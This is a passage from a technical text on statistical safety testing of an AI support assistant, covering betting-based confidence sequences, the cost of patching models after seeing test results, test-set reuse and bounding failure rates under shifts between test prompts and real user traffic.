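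| The number of tests | The tester fixed n in advance | A bound that holds at every n at once |
| The model, or the claim about it | The model and the claim existed before the tests | Fresh tests, or a correction for what the developers learned |

Adaptive selection and early stopping do not change the model, so the failure rate F stays constant throughout the campaign and one argument covers both. Patching the model changes F, so it needs separate treatment.

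Stopping as soon as the results pass, and extending the run otherwise, raises the chance of passing a model that fails too often. Suppose a model fails on exactly 1% of requests, and the tester plans to pass it if 299 tests produce no failures. If a test fails, the tester extends the run to 473 tests with one failure allowed, then if needed to 628 with two, and then to 773 with three. Each plan alone would pass this model just under 5% of the time. A tester who allows the first extension passes it 7.6% of the time, and one who allows all three passes it 10.7% of the time. With no limit on extensions, the model would almost surely pass. *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the same temptation in online experiments, where an experimenter with an inconclusive interval collects more data until the result looks clear.

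### Betting against a failure rate

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, derive bounds from a gambling game. To show that the failure rate is below some candidate value m, such as 1%, the tester bets that failures will be rarer than m predicts. The rules make the game fair if the rate is m, so large winnings are evidence against m. The literature writes the risk δ as α, and so do the formulas below. The game runs as follows:

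1. The tester starts with a wealth of 1.
2. Before each test, the tester fixes the selection probabilities Q and a bet λ, using only earlier results.
3. The tester draws an input x from Q, runs the model, and records Y = 1 for a failure or 0 for a pass. The weight is w = P(x)/Q(x).
4. The wealth is multiplied by 1 + λ(wY − m).
5. If the wealth ever reaches 1/α, the tester rules out m.

A bet on few failures has a negative λ. A pass then multiplies the wealth by 1 + |λ|m, and a failure with weight w multiplies it by 1 − |λ|(w − m). The wealth cannot fall below zero, even after a failure with the largest weight B, so |λ| can be at most 1/(B − m).

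Whatever the earlier results, the expected value of wY on the next test is F, because the weight cancels the effect of selection. The expected factor is therefore 1 + λ(F − m). This equals 1 if F = m and is below 1 if F is larger than m, because λ is negative. So if the true rate is m or worse, no betting strategy can make the wealth grow on average. The wealth is then a supermartingale, a process whose expected next value never exceeds its present value. This holds even if the results are dependent or Q changes between tests.

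By Ville's inequality (1939), a nonnegative supermartingale that starts at 1 has probability at most α of ever reaching 1/α. For example, if α = 0.05 and the tester stops as soon as the wealth reaches 20, the average wealth at stopping is at most 1. Runs that reach 20 contribute at least 20 times their probability to that average, so their probability is at most 1/20. Because the inequality covers the whole game, the tester may stop at any time for any reason.

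The tester can use one set of results to play the same game for every candidate rate m at once. After each test, the remaining candidates form an interval, and the series of intervals is a confidence sequence. An interval can exclude the true rate F only if the game at m = F reaches 1/α, and the probability that this happens at any point in the campaign is at most α. A tester who wants to check only one limit needs to play only the game at that limit.

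Waudby-Smith and Ramdas also prove that every fair game of this kind about the mean of bounded results has the product form above, so the tester can choose only the bets. Bad bets make the bound wider, but it remains valid.

### Clean runs under a weight cap

In a clean run every test passes, so the tester does best with the largest bet, |λ| = 1/(B − m). Each pass then multiplies the wealth by B/(B − m), which is 1/(1 − m/B). The wealth reaches 1/α when

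n ≥ ln α / ln(1 − m/B)

If the tester draws from P, every weight is 1, and the formula gives the fixed-sample figure of 299 tests for a 1% limit. Watching every result and being free to stop early therefore requires no extra tests in this case. Adaptive selection increases the required number only through B, the largest weight. The failure search has a largest weight of 18 and needs 5,391 clean tests. Drawing half the tests from P caps the weights at 2 and reduces the number to 598.

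Solving for m gives an upper bound of B(1 − α^(1/n)) after n clean tests. At 95% confidence, this is roughly 3B/n, which is the rule of three multiplied by the weight cap B.

The figure of 598 is almost exactly twice 299. About 299 of the 598 tests are random draws from P, and they would support the same bound if the tester threw the rest away. In a clean run, the searched half adds next to nothing to the bound. (It adds a little if the tester uses the true largest weight, 1.89, which lowers the requirement to 567.)

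This gives a simple way to include human experts, who cannot say how likely they were to write a given prompt. The tester can base the bound on random draws alone and let developers learn from the experts' probes. The bound holds even if the tester uses both sets of results to decide when to stop, as long as nobody changes the model during testing.

### What one failure costs

Under the even mixture of random and searched tests, about 4.7% of the support assistant's tests fail, or 28 in 598, so it will almost never finish a run without a failure. Most of these failures weaken the case for the model only slightly, because they occur on obfuscated requests, which are rare in use. The table shows how each result changes the wealth in the game against m = 1%, with the largest bet that a cap of 2 allows.

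| Result | Weight | Wealth multiplied by | Passes needed to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | any | 1.005 | |
| Failure on an obfuscated request | 0.022 | 0.994 | 2 |
| Failure in a long conversation | 1.29 | 0.36 | 205 |
| Failure on an ordinary request | 1.89 | 0.053 | 587 |

One failure on an ordinary request removes nearly all the evidence from a whole campaign. With random draws from P and the largest bet, any failure permanently reduces the wealth to zero, which matches the fixed plan of 299 tests with no failures allowed.

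A tester who expects some failures should bet less. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas suggest limiting each bet to a half or three quarters of the maximum, which raises the number of random draws a clean run needs from 299 to 595 or 397, respectively. The tester can also hedge by putting half the initial wealth on the largest bet and half on a bet of half that size. A clean run then takes 352 tests. One failure wipes out the first half and cuts the current value of the second by 50%, but the tester can still rule out a 1% failure rate after 871 tests in total. A tester who had planned for one failure from the start would have needed only 473, so deciding along the way takes more tests once failures occur.

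The next table compares designs for testing the support assistant, whose true failure rate is 0.28%, against a limit of 1%. The last two columns assume the best constant bet, which the tester would have to guess from a pilot run. Their values are the required growth in log wealth, ln 20, divided by the average growth per test.

| Design | Largest weight | Tests if none fail | Typical tests for the support assistant | Failures found on the way |
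|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draws from P | 1 | 299 | 820 | 2 |
| Neyman allocation | 1.28 | 382 | 760 | 8 |
| Half from P, half from the search | capped at 2 | 598 | 1,180 | 55 |
| Failure search | 18 | 5,391 | 10,400 | 940 |

Once failures occur, using the weighted results from the searched half instead of ignoring them lowers the total number of tests needed from about 1,640 to 1,180. The even mixture takes roughly 40% more tests than random sampling, but it still gives a valid bound and produces more than twenty times as many failures for developers to study.

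### Unknown weights and unreliable predictions

Waudby-Smith and colleagues extend the betting method to experiments whose selection probabilities change as results come in, without relying on the largest weight. In their example, most patients receive a new treatment with probability 1/5, but a small high-risk group receives it with probability 1/1,000. Most weights are therefore 5, but the largest is 1,000, so a bound that depends on it would be far too wide.

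Their basic upper bound weights passes instead of failures. The quantity w(1 − Y) has expected value 1 − F and is never negative, so the tester can bet on it without knowing B. This works poorly when failures are rare, because the weights vary from test to test even when nothing fails, and that variation makes a difference of one percentage point hard to detect. Under the even mixture, a run with no failures would typically need about 49,000 tests to rule out 1%, instead of 598.

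The paper's "doubly robust" version repairs this by subtracting a prediction of each result and adding back the prediction's average over P. If the tester predicts that every test will pass, the quantity becomes 1 − wY, and the bet is again on weighted failures with a cap. Better predictions can lower the variance further, but even poor ones leave the method valid, because validity comes from the known selection probabilities and the weights. *Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification* (2026) emphasizes this point for a similar construction.

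As with the unbiased estimate, the tester needs to know the probability of each selection at the time of the draw, and every input that occurs in use must have a nonzero probability of being selected. When reviewers judge a batch of outputs together, the tester must fix the bets for the whole batch before any of its results arrive.

The same reasoning applies when an automated judge scores every output and humans check only some. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (Ao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies companies that choose between customer-service systems this way. The average is biased if humans check more of the outputs where the judge seems unsure, so the paper divides each correction to the judge's score by the probability that a human checked that output. The resulting confidence sequences remain valid when the company chooses checks adaptively and stops at any time,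 and an extension covers verdicts that arrive late.

### When uniform sampling beats an adaptive rule

A rule that picks informative tests can still produce a worse bound than random draws. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, examine this for a new model on a fixed set of questions. They use earlier models' results to predict the chance that the new model answers each question correctly, then build a confidence sequence for its average accuracy. Their adaptive rule sets the selection probabilities so that wealth grows as fast as possible at whichever end of the current interval has the slower growth.

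They test two kinds of game. One is the betting game, which uses predictions to reduce variance. The other multiplies the wealth by a likelihood ratio, which is the predicted chance of each result divided by its chance under the closest set of question probabilities that average to m. If the predictions are exactly right, no other valid game grows faster on average for the same selection rule. Prediction errors directly slow this game's growth, while in the betting game they only add variance.

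In simulations with 500 questions, Hsu and Shekhar counted the queries needed to shrink the interval to a width between 0.05 and 0.15. The betting game did much worse with the adaptive rule than with uniform sampling, even when the rule used every question's true probability, because small selection probabilities force small bets. When real predictions replaced the true probabilities, no rule was best in all five settings, but betting with uniform sampling was competitive in every one.

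The weight cap explains much of this. In the experiments with predictions, the adaptive rule reserved only 5% of its probability for uniform sampling, which permits weights of up to 20. The same cap would raise the number of clean runs required for a 1% limit from 299 to 5,990. Adaptive selection has to gain a lot elsewhere to offset that increase, and it can't when most questions have similar chances of failure.

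The study is preliminary, and its experiments with predictions used only eight simulated sets of answers, with two runs on each. Its code checks candidate values only on a grid, a shortcut that Hsu and Shekhar say is not valid in general. An interval 0.05 wide is also far too wide to be useful for a failure rate below 1%. But the mechanism they identify should be stronger for rare failures, because limits on the bet matter most when nearly every result is a pass.

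### One bound for all use, or one for each group

Companies often want to report a failure rate for each kind of request as well as an overall rate. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (Hait, 2026) calculates what this requires when the tester can stop at any time. If the only target is the average over a known mix of groups, the tester should pool all results into one game, with draws from P as the default. If each group needs its own interval, the tester must divide the risk α among the groups and collect separate evidence for each.

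In the simplest case, with J equally common groups, Hait shows that combining separate intervals makes the overall interval at least √J times as wide as pooling does, so the number of tests needed grows at least in proportion to J. A 1% bound on all three of the support assistant's groups at once takes 408 clean tests per group, or 1,224 in total, compared with 299 for one pooled bound. But the separate bounds would reveal the 10% failure rate on obfuscated requests, and the company could recombine them if the mix of requests changed.

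Using separate intervals also changes the best way to divide the tests among groups. The overall interval's width is then the weighted sum of the separate widths. Hait shows that, in a long campaign, this sum is smallest when each group's share of the tests is proportional to (P_g σ_g)^(2/3). For the support assistant, the shares are 59%, 27% and 13%, compared with 70%, 22% and 7% under Neyman allocation. Hait also points to sharper methods for combining groups, so the √J penalty applies to separate intervals but not to every test that uses group data.

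A company that is unsure of its future traffic can require the model to pass a separate test for each of several traffic mixes listed in advance. Each test can use the full α, because a wrong approval can happen only if a mix with a rate above the limit passes its own test, and the chance of that is at most α.

### Changing the model after seeing results

All of these bounds assume that the model stays fixed. Suppose a model fails on 5% of requests, and 299 random tests produce about 15 failures. Its developers add a filter that blocks those exact prompts and rerun the same tests. The second run has no failures, so the formula gives a bound of 1%, but users still see failures on nearly 5% of requests. Betting does not help, because the filter makes the reused prompts pass regardless of the failure rate on other prompts.

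If the developers had written 20 versions before anyone ran a test, the tester could divide α by 20 as before and require 597 clean tests instead of 299. Without this correction, if all 20 fail on 1% of requests and their failures are independent, the chance that at least one passes all 299 tests is 64%.

When developers write patches in response to test results, the possible versions are harder to count. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) instead count the messages the developers could have received. If the choice of a version depends on the test set only through a message with K possible values, the test set could have led to at most K versions, and the chance of a false pass is at most K times that for a single fixed version.

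Take 20 attempts on one hidden test set, with a 1% limit and 95% confidence:

| What developers learn after each failed attempt | Tests in the set |
|---|---|
| Only that the version did not pass | 597 |
| How many tests failed | about 18,900 |
| Which tests failed | no number is enough |

If developers learn only that an attempt did not pass, they get the same message after every failure, so the 20 versions can be treated as fixed in advance. A count of failures can take n different values each time, so 19 counts can lead to n^19 versions. A list of failed tests can take 2^n values, and the resulting bound, 2^n × 0.99^n = 1.98^n, is above 1 for every n, so it guarantees nothing. These are worst cases. Honest developers who look for the general cause of a failure will overfit far less than a filter does, but the test results can't prove that they worked this way.

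The surest remedy is to draw new tests after each patch. Developers may then study every old failure, because the new tests are independent of what they learned. The company still has 20 chances to pass a bad model, so each version needs 597 clean tests. If nobody knows how many rounds there will be, the tester can allot round r a risk of α/(r(r + 1)). These risks add up to at most α over any number of rounds, and the twentieth round needs 900 clean tests.

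Reusing old prompts mainly saves the work of getting new ones, since each new version still has to answer every prompt and someone has to judge the answers. Drawing new prompts from a large log of real requests takes almost no work, so reuse is tempting mainly when experts have to write the prompts.

Changing the claim after seeing the results has the same effect as changing the model. A company that tests five categories of harm and reports a bound for whichever had no failures has made five attempts, so it needs 459 tests in each category instead of 299. This correction works because the company could list the five claims beforehand. If reviewers look at a failed output and then decide that such replies should not count as failures, there is no list of possible claims to correct for, so the tester has to apply the new scoring rule to fresh tests.

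### Measuring what leaked from the test set

Counting messages treats every possible message as equally dangerous. Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, instead measure how strongly the choice actually depends on chance variation in the results. Suppose an analyst computes several averages from n independent observations and chooses one, T, to report. The average error that the choice introduces satisfies

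|bias| ≤ σ · √(2I/n)

where σ describes the spread of a single result and is at most ½ for results between 0 and 1. I is the mutual information between the choice and the computed averages, in natural units (1 bit is 0.69 of these). If the analyst chooses without looking, I is zero and so is the bias. If the analyst picks the best of 20, I is at most ln 20, or 3.0. Picking at random among the best five of 20 similar versions lowers it to ln 4, or 1.4, so some deliberate randomness in the choice reduces the possible bias.

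The bound is weak for rare failures. With 299 tests and a choice among 20 versions, it allows a bias of 7.1 percentage points. Reducing that to half a point takes about 60,000 tests. The bound also limits only the average bias over many campaigns, not the chance that one campaign goes badly wrong. Dwork and colleagues point out that a leak of one bit of mutual information could raise the probability of an error from one in a million to 2.5%. They propose a stricter measure, max-information, which limits how much any message can change the probability of any test set. One bit of max-information can at most double the chance of an error.

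Their "reusable holdout" controls the leak directly. Developers can study an open set of prompts freely, but only a program called Thresholdout has access to a hidden set. When developers submit a version, Thresholdout compares its failure rates on the two sets. If the rates differ by less than a threshold, which includes some random noise, the program returns the rate on the open set, so the developers learn only that the two roughly agree. If the rates differ by more, it returns the hidden rate with noise added and deducts one from a budget. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

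The number of hidden prompts required grows only with the logarithm of the number of versions, so developers can submit many versions as long as few of them overfit. But the number of prompts also grows with the inverse square of the margin. For 20 versions, a margin of one percentage point, 95% confidence and a budget of one disagreement, the paper's noise level and sample-size condition require more than ten million hidden prompts. Thresholdout is therefore better suited to large datasets and coarse comparisons of accuracy than to certifying that failures are rare.

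### Repeated updates and the winner's curse

Some claims about updated models remain valid when tests are reused because they are weaker than a claim about the failure rate in deployment. *Pay Once, Certify Every Round* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies programs that improve themselves in rounds. In each round, the program proposes edited copies of itself, and a certificate called BranchCert determines whether any copy beats the current version by a required amount on a fixed set of tasks.

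The copies may depend on everything that happened in earlier rounds. Once the copies exist, BranchCert draws a new random order of the tasks and runs the tasks in that order until a betting game settles the comparison. The order is independent of the copies, so the early tasks are a fair sample of the whole set. BranchCert can use earlier scores as predictions to speed up the game if it fixes those predictions before drawing the order. The rounds share one error budget, as in the scheme for fresh tests above.

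In six recorded runs where a language model rewrote its own system prompt, BranchCert decided every round after reading 19.4% of the scores on average, and made no wrong decisions. A method that assumed the worst case for every unread score needed to read 39.9%. BranchCert's guarantee covers only the fixed tasks, so it would correctly accept a copy that did better on them by memorising the answers. Wang and colleagues therefore tested the accepted edits separately on fresh tasks, and found that they raised accuracy.

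Selection can make a reused test set safer for checking whether an update improves a model. The best score among many versions is usually inflated by luck, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse. *When the Winner's Curse Protects* (Chen and Li, 2026) considers a company that picks the best of several models on a panel of test items, trains an update of the winner, and asks whether the update is an improvement. If the company reuses the same panel, the update has to beat the old model's inflated score, which makes a false improvement less likely.

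Chen and Li prove this for an exact McNemar test, which looks only at items where one version succeeds and the other fails. If the update is no better, each such item is at least as likely to be a new error as a repair. The chance that such an update would repair at least eight of nine of these items is at most 2%. Reuse also saves model runs, because the old model's answers are already on file. With 256 new runs, the company can compare the two versions on 256 old items, but on only 128 fresh ones. However, in two experiments planned in advance, Chen and Li could not show that the larger sample led to better decisions than a well-calibrated test on fresh items.

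The proof requires the company to have fixed the recipe for each update, including its data and random seeds, before seeing the panel results. Chen and Li construct a case in which choosing the update by its panel results breaks the guarantee. A safety patch written after reading the failed prompts also violates this requirement, so the old model's inflated score then offers no assurance. The argument also doesn't extend to the chosen model's own failure rate, because the luck that makes an update harder to approve also makes that model look safer than it is.

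## Carrying a bound from the tests to deployment

The bounds so far assume that the tester knows P exactly and that the model's chance of failing on each input stays the same. Companies can rarely count on either. They take many of their tests from public benchmarks or earlier products, and users change what they ask for after release.

Without an assumption that links the test distribution Q to the deployment distribution P, a test run with no failures puts no bound on the failure rate in deployment. Kaur proves this with a model that fails on every input in some region A and on no others. If Q almost never produces inputs from A but nearly all deployment inputs fall in A, the tests will almost surely find no failures, and the model will fail nearly all the time in deployment. For example, suppose the support assistant fails on exactly the requests that have a spreadsheet attached. If one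 test input in 100,000 has a spreadsheet but half of all real requests do, 299 tests will produce no failures with probability 99.7%, while the failure rate in deployment is 50%.

Attackers can deliberately create a gap between tests and deployment. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, point out that an attacker who finds one input that a classifier misclassifies can send it repeatedly. An input that was one in a million when the tester drew the sample can then make up as much of the traffic as the attacker likes.

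### Benchmark prompts and real requests

Kaur measured how far two common safety benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, are from ordinary use by comparing their prompts with 9,089 user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The comparison scored similarity by shared words and, separately, by text embeddings. Benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to 0.19 to each other, but only about 0.06 to the real queries. By other distance measures, the two benchmarks were about as far from each other as from the queries.

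The formulas below need probabilities, so these similarity scores can't be used in them. Prompts on any narrow subject would also be more similar to each other than to general traffic. The result still makes it hard to assume that Q is close to P.

The comparison uses queries from ordinary use, so it does not show that the benchmarks are far from real attacks. An adversarial benchmark could differ greatly from ordinary queries and still be close to what attackers send, as its designers intend. To find out, researchers would need a large collection of real attack traffic. Kaur knows of no public one and considers building one more urgent than enlarging the benchmarks.

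### Known weights

The most useful linking assumption is covariate shift: the mix of inputs changes, but f(x) does not. Write F_P and F_Q for the failure rates under P and Q. If no importance weight exceeds B, then

F_P = Σ Q(x) · w(x) · f(x) ≤ B · F_Q

Suppose the company buys a pool of tests with 40% ordinary requests, 30% long conversations and 30% obfuscated requests, and that the requests within each group are typical of that group in deployment. If the groups' shares in deployment are 90%, 9% and 1%, the weights are 2.25, 0.3 and 0.033, so B, the largest weight, is 2.25. To show that F_P is at most 1%, the tester must show that F_Q is at most 0.44%, which takes 673 clean tests instead of 299.

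Multiplying by B gives a loose bound when the support assistant fails some tests. It fails on 3.34% of this pool, mostly on obfuscated requests, so the bound cannot fall below 7.5% however many tests the company runs. *PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2021) avoids this with rejection sampling. The tester keeps each test with probability w(x)/B. The chance of drawing input x and keeping it is Q(x) · w(x)/B = P(x)/B, so the tests that remain are random draws from P. Out of 673 tests, the tester keeps about 299, made up of 269 ordinary requests, 27 long conversations and 3 obfuscated requests.

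This discarding gains nothing when no test fails, but it gains a lot when some do. The 299 remaining tests contain 0.84 failures on average, and the tester can apply the exact binomial bound to them. The plan that allows one failure in 473 tests would need about 1,060 tests from the pool. The tester must make the random choices only once, because repeating them until the failures drop out makes the bound invalid. The betting bound from the previous section uses every result.

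Park and colleagues tested these methods on image classifiers that output a set of possible labels. The sets were allowed to miss the correct label at most 10% of the time. They calibrated the sets on images in six styles, such as sketches and clip art, and then applied them to one style at a time. When they ignored the shift, the sets missed the correct label on 36% of infographics. Dividing the permitted error by B kept the error below 10%, but for clip art and infographics it did so by including all 345 labels in every set.

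### Estimated weights

A company usually has to estimate P from its logs, and errors in the resulting weights carry over to the bound. Park and colleagues account for these errors by putting an interval around each weight. They allow a risk δ_w that some interval misses the true weight and a risk δ_C that the sampled tests are unrepresentative, so the final bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ_C − δ_w. To cover the worst case, they use the highest weight in the interval for every failure and the lowest for every pass.

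Suppose the company sorts 1,000 logged requests into three groups of 900, 90 and 10. If it allots half of its 5% risk to estimating the shares, the upper limit for ordinary requests is about 92%, B rises to about 2.3, and the tester needs about 850 clean tests instead of 673. Most of the increase comes from splitting the risk, not from the wider weights. If the company allots only one percentage point to the shares, about 740 tests are enough.

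Park and colleagues also tried single estimates of the weights instead of intervals. They got these estimates by sorting images into bins and comparing the bins' shares before and after the shift. The average error then exceeded the 10% limit in three of nine settings. Using intervals kept it between 4.9% and 7.8% but produced larger label sets.

Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, study a related task: choosing a decision threshold so that the expected loss stays below a target. With 100 candidate thresholds and 10,000 labelled examples, their guarantee allows the loss to exceed the target by 1.8 percentage points when nothing shifts. This excess grows in proportion to the largest weight, so a cap of 2.25 raises it to 4.0 points. For estimated weights ŵ and losses between 0 and 1, they show that the error in the weighted loss is at most

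Σ Q(x) · |ŵ(x) − w(x)|

This is far too cautious for rare failures. If the company estimates its traffic as 92%, 7% and 1% instead of 90%, 9% and 1%, the formula allows for an error of four percentage points. The calculated failure rate would be 0.262% instead of 0.28%, because a mistake about the share of a group that rarely fails has little effect on the total. Using a separate interval for each group's weight takes this into account, unlike using only the total error in the weights.

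Aldirawi and colleagues also warn that capping large weights makes estimates steadier but biased. In the earlier failure search, ordinary requests had a weight of 18. If the tester capped it at 5, the expected estimate for the support assistant would fall from 0.28% to 0.215%.

Estimating a separate weight for each possible prompt, without groups, is infeasible. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, prove that even under very strong assumptions, the number of samples a learner needs can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. Most of these samples can be unlabelled, but the number of possible prompts is so large that collecting enough would still be impractical. Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, show that the covariate shift assumption alone does not guarantee successful learning. They construct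 pairs of tasks that the available data cannot distinguish, although reweighting the training examples greatly helps in one and does great damage in the other. A tester with a fixed model faces an easier problem than a learner does, but still needs a trustworthy cap on the weights. Grouping requests provides one, but requires assuming that the tests in each group are typical of that group.

### Limits on the distance between P and Q

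A tester who cannot name the weights may still be willing to assume that P and Q are close overall. The simplest measure is the total variation distance, TV = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|, which is the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any set of inputs. The difference F_P − F_Q equals Σ [P(x) − Q(x)] · f(x). Since f(x) lies between 0 and 1, this sum is largest when the model fails exactly where P exceeds Q, and it then equals TV. So

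F_P ≤ F_Q + TV

The chi-squared divergence, χ² = Σ Q(x) · (w(x) − 1)², measures how much the weights vary. The difference F_P − F_Q is the covariance under Q between w(x) and f(x). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a covariance is at most the product of the two standard deviations, and the variance of f(x) is at most F_Q(1 − F_Q). Therefore

F_P ≤ F_Q + √(χ² · F_Q(1 − F_Q))

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL = Σ P(x) · ln(P(x)/Q(x)), averages the logarithm of the weight over use. Reducing each input to a pass or a failure can only bring the two distributions closer, so

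F_P · ln(F_P/F_Q) + (1 − F_P) · ln((1 − F_P)/(1 − F_Q)) ≤ KL

and the tester solves for the largest F_P that satisfies this.

The table applies all of these to the purchased pool.

| What the tester assumes | Value for the pool | Bound on use if F_Q is at most 1% | Clean tests for a 1% bound on use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest weight | 2.25 | 2.25% | 673 |
| Chi-squared divergence | 1.05 | 11.2% | about 32,000 |
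| Kullback–Leibler divergence | 0.59 | 24.7% | more than 10²⁸ |
| Total variation | 0.50 | 51% | no number is enough |

The weight cap does so much better because it multiplies a small failure rate, while total variation adds the whole distance to it. The order reverses when the tests omit a rare kind of real request. If such requests make up 0.1% of use and the rest of the traffic matches the tests, total variation adds only 0.1 percentage points. The other three measures are infinite because they divide by a Q(x) of zero.

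An assumed distance is hard to check. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, note that nobody can estimate total variation accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions. For example, nearly every long text prompt is unique, so even two samples from the same traffic share almost no prompts and look completely different.

### A measurable distance with an unmeasurable remainder

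Ben-David and colleagues replace total variation with a distance d that depends on a class H of classifiers. For each pair of classifiers in H, they compare how often the two disagree under each distribution, and they define d as twice the largest difference. A tester can estimate such a distance from inputs alone by training a classifier to tell test inputs from real ones.

Their theorem concerns the error of a classifier that moves from one distribution to another. A tester can apply it to the trivial classifier that predicts "pass" for every request, since its error is then the failure rate:

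F_P ≤ F_Q + ½ d + λ + a term for sampling error

The last term is large. It depends on the VC dimension of H, a measure of how flexible the class is. With a VC dimension of 100 and a million unlabelled inputs from each distribution, it is still about 22 percentage points.

The bigger problem is λ, the lowest total error, summed over the two distributions, that any one classifier in H makes when predicting failures. No group of the support assistant's requests fails more than half the time, so a classifier that sees only the group does best by always predicting "pass", and it errs exactly when a request fails. For the purchased pool, λ is then 3.34% + 0.28% = 3.62%, and 0.28% is the failure rate the tester set out to bound. A class that predicts failures better would make λ smaller, but showing this requires judged outputs from real use, which the tester could use directly in the clean-run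 formula.

Researchers have tried to remove λ, which arises because the proof compares both distributions through one shared classifier. *On $f$-Divergence Principled Domain Adaptation* (2024) describes a version that compares them through the true labelling rules instead, which replaces λ with the error that one distribution's rule makes on the other. This error is zero under pure covariate shift with fixed outcomes. But the argument requires the true rules to be close to some classifier in H, which the tester can't verify either.

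### When the mix of requests drifts

Suppose the company drew 299 clean tests from its original traffic and has a 1% bound. Some months later, obfuscated requests have become more common, and traffic is now 72% ordinary requests, 8% long conversations and 20% obfuscated requests. The support assistant's failure rate has risen from 0.28% to 2.15%, even though the model has not changed.

The share of obfuscated requests has grown twentyfold, so the weight cap is 20 and the 1% bound becomes 20%. The total variation distance is 0.19, and adding it to 1% also gives 20%. The chi-squared and Kullback–Leibler bounds round to 20% too.

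They agree because each allows for the same worst case, a model that always fails on obfuscated requests and never on anything else. Its failure rate is 1% under the old mix and 20% under the new one. A tester who knows only the old overall bound and the two mixes cannot rule this model out, so no formula can give a lower valid bound without more information about where the failures are.

### Bounding each group separately

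As the previous section showed, bounding the failure rate at 1% in all three of the assistant's groups at once, with 95% joint confidence, takes 408 clean tests per group. If a model passes, the same confidence applies to a 1% bound on its overall failure rate under any mix of the groups, because the overall rate is a weighted average of the group rates.

The support assistant would not pass, because it fails on a tenth of obfuscated requests. But the tester can compute an upper bound for each group from however many failures occur in that group, then combine the bounds for any mix of groups. The table uses the results of a typical campaign.

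| Input group | Failures in 408 tests | Upper bound for the group | Contribution under the original mix | Contribution after the drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests | 0 | 1.0% | 0.90% | 0.72% |
| Long conversations | 4 | 2.6% | 0.24% | 0.21% |
| Obfuscated requests | 41 | 13.7% | 0.14% | 2.74% |
| All use | | | 1.3% | 3.7% |

After the drift, the bound is 3.7% instead of 20%, against a true rate of 2.15%. The three group bounds hold simultaneously with 95% confidence, so the company can recalculate the overall bound for any new mix it finds in its logs without running more tests. This method requires 1,224 tests, and under the original mix its bound is slightly weaker than the one 299 random tests with no failures would give.

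More groups protect against more kinds of drift but require more tests. The number of clean tests per group rises slowly, from 408 with three groups to 688 with fifty, but fifty groups need 34,400 in total. In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculate how many examples are needed when some failures are expected, for systems that act only when their confidence is high and otherwise hand the case to a person. To have an 80% chance of certifying an error rate below 10% when the true rate is 5%, a company needs 179 examples for one group, 450 for each of 50 groups and 600 for each of 500. The number rises far more as the true rate approaches the limit, reaching 13,407 per group with 50 groups and a true rate of 9%.

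Merging small groups saves tests, but the bound for a merged group holds only while the mix inside it stays the same. The merged groups also have to make sense to the people who rely on the result. When Priye and colleagues forbade merges between different scenarios in a dataset of requests to a conversational assistant, they could certify 17 to 25 percentage points less of the traffic.

Group bounds fail when a new kind of input appears inside a group. Suppose all the obfuscated tests used misspellings and foreign alphabets, and users then invent a trick that works 80% of the time. If half of the obfuscated requests use it, the group's failure rate rises from 10% to 45%, above the bound of 13.7%. Under the original mix, the overall rate would be 0.63%, below the combined bound of 1.3%, but after the drift it would be 9.2%.

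### Abstaining on unfamiliar requests

A company can also keep its bound by refusing the requests that the tests did not cover, or passing them to a person. If a filter holds back every input whose weight exceeds B, the remaining failures are at most B · F_Q as a share of all requests. After the drift, a filter that holds back all obfuscated requests leaves weights of at most 0.89. The original 1% bound then becomes 0.89%, and the true rate falls to 0.15%, but the assistant no longer answers a fifth of its users.

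Goldwasser and colleagues build a theory of classifiers that abstain in this way, called PQ learning, though in their notation P is the distribution of the training examples and Q the new one. The learner receives labelled examples from the old distribution and unlabelled inputs from the new one. With probability at least 1 − δ, the abstention rate on old inputs plus the error rate on new inputs must be at most ε. This limits abstention on old inputs, and the abstention rate on new inputs can exceed the old rate by at most the total variation distance between the two distributions. The filter above reaches this limit, because it held back 1% of requests before the drift and 20% after it, and the distance is 19 points.

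The algorithm of Goldwasser and colleagues first trains an ordinary classifier on the labelled examples, then looks for other classifiers in the same class that agree with it on those examples but often disagree with it on the new inputs. The labels don't show which classifier is right where they disagree, so the algorithm abstains there. This takes many more examples than ordinary learning because, leaving out constants and logarithms, the error falls in proportion to √(d/n) instead of d/n, where d is the VC dimension and n is the number of examples. With d = 10, an error of 1% would take on the order of 100,000 examples instead of 1,000. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on the square-root rate.

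Another approach, testable learning with distribution shift, lets the learner refuse the whole new distribution if it detects a change. Goel, Shetty and colleagues (2024) observe in *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* that earlier algorithms of this kind could refuse everything after a tiny shift. Their own algorithms tolerate a total variation distance about as large as the permitted error. For a 1% target, that is a shift of roughly one percentage point, so a drift of 19 points could still trigger a refusal. Their results also assume that training inputs follow a simple known distribution, such as a Gaussian, which real prompts do not.

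Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023), in *Reliable learning in challenging environments*, give guarantees for single predictions. Their learner guarantees a prediction only if all the classifiers in its class that fit the training data agree on it. If the true rule belongs to the class, a guaranteed prediction is correct whichever distribution the input came from, though a shift can make guarantees rarer. For a language model, nobody can name a class of rules that is sure to contain the true one and small enough for its members to agree, so the method is more an ideal for a filter than something a company could apply.

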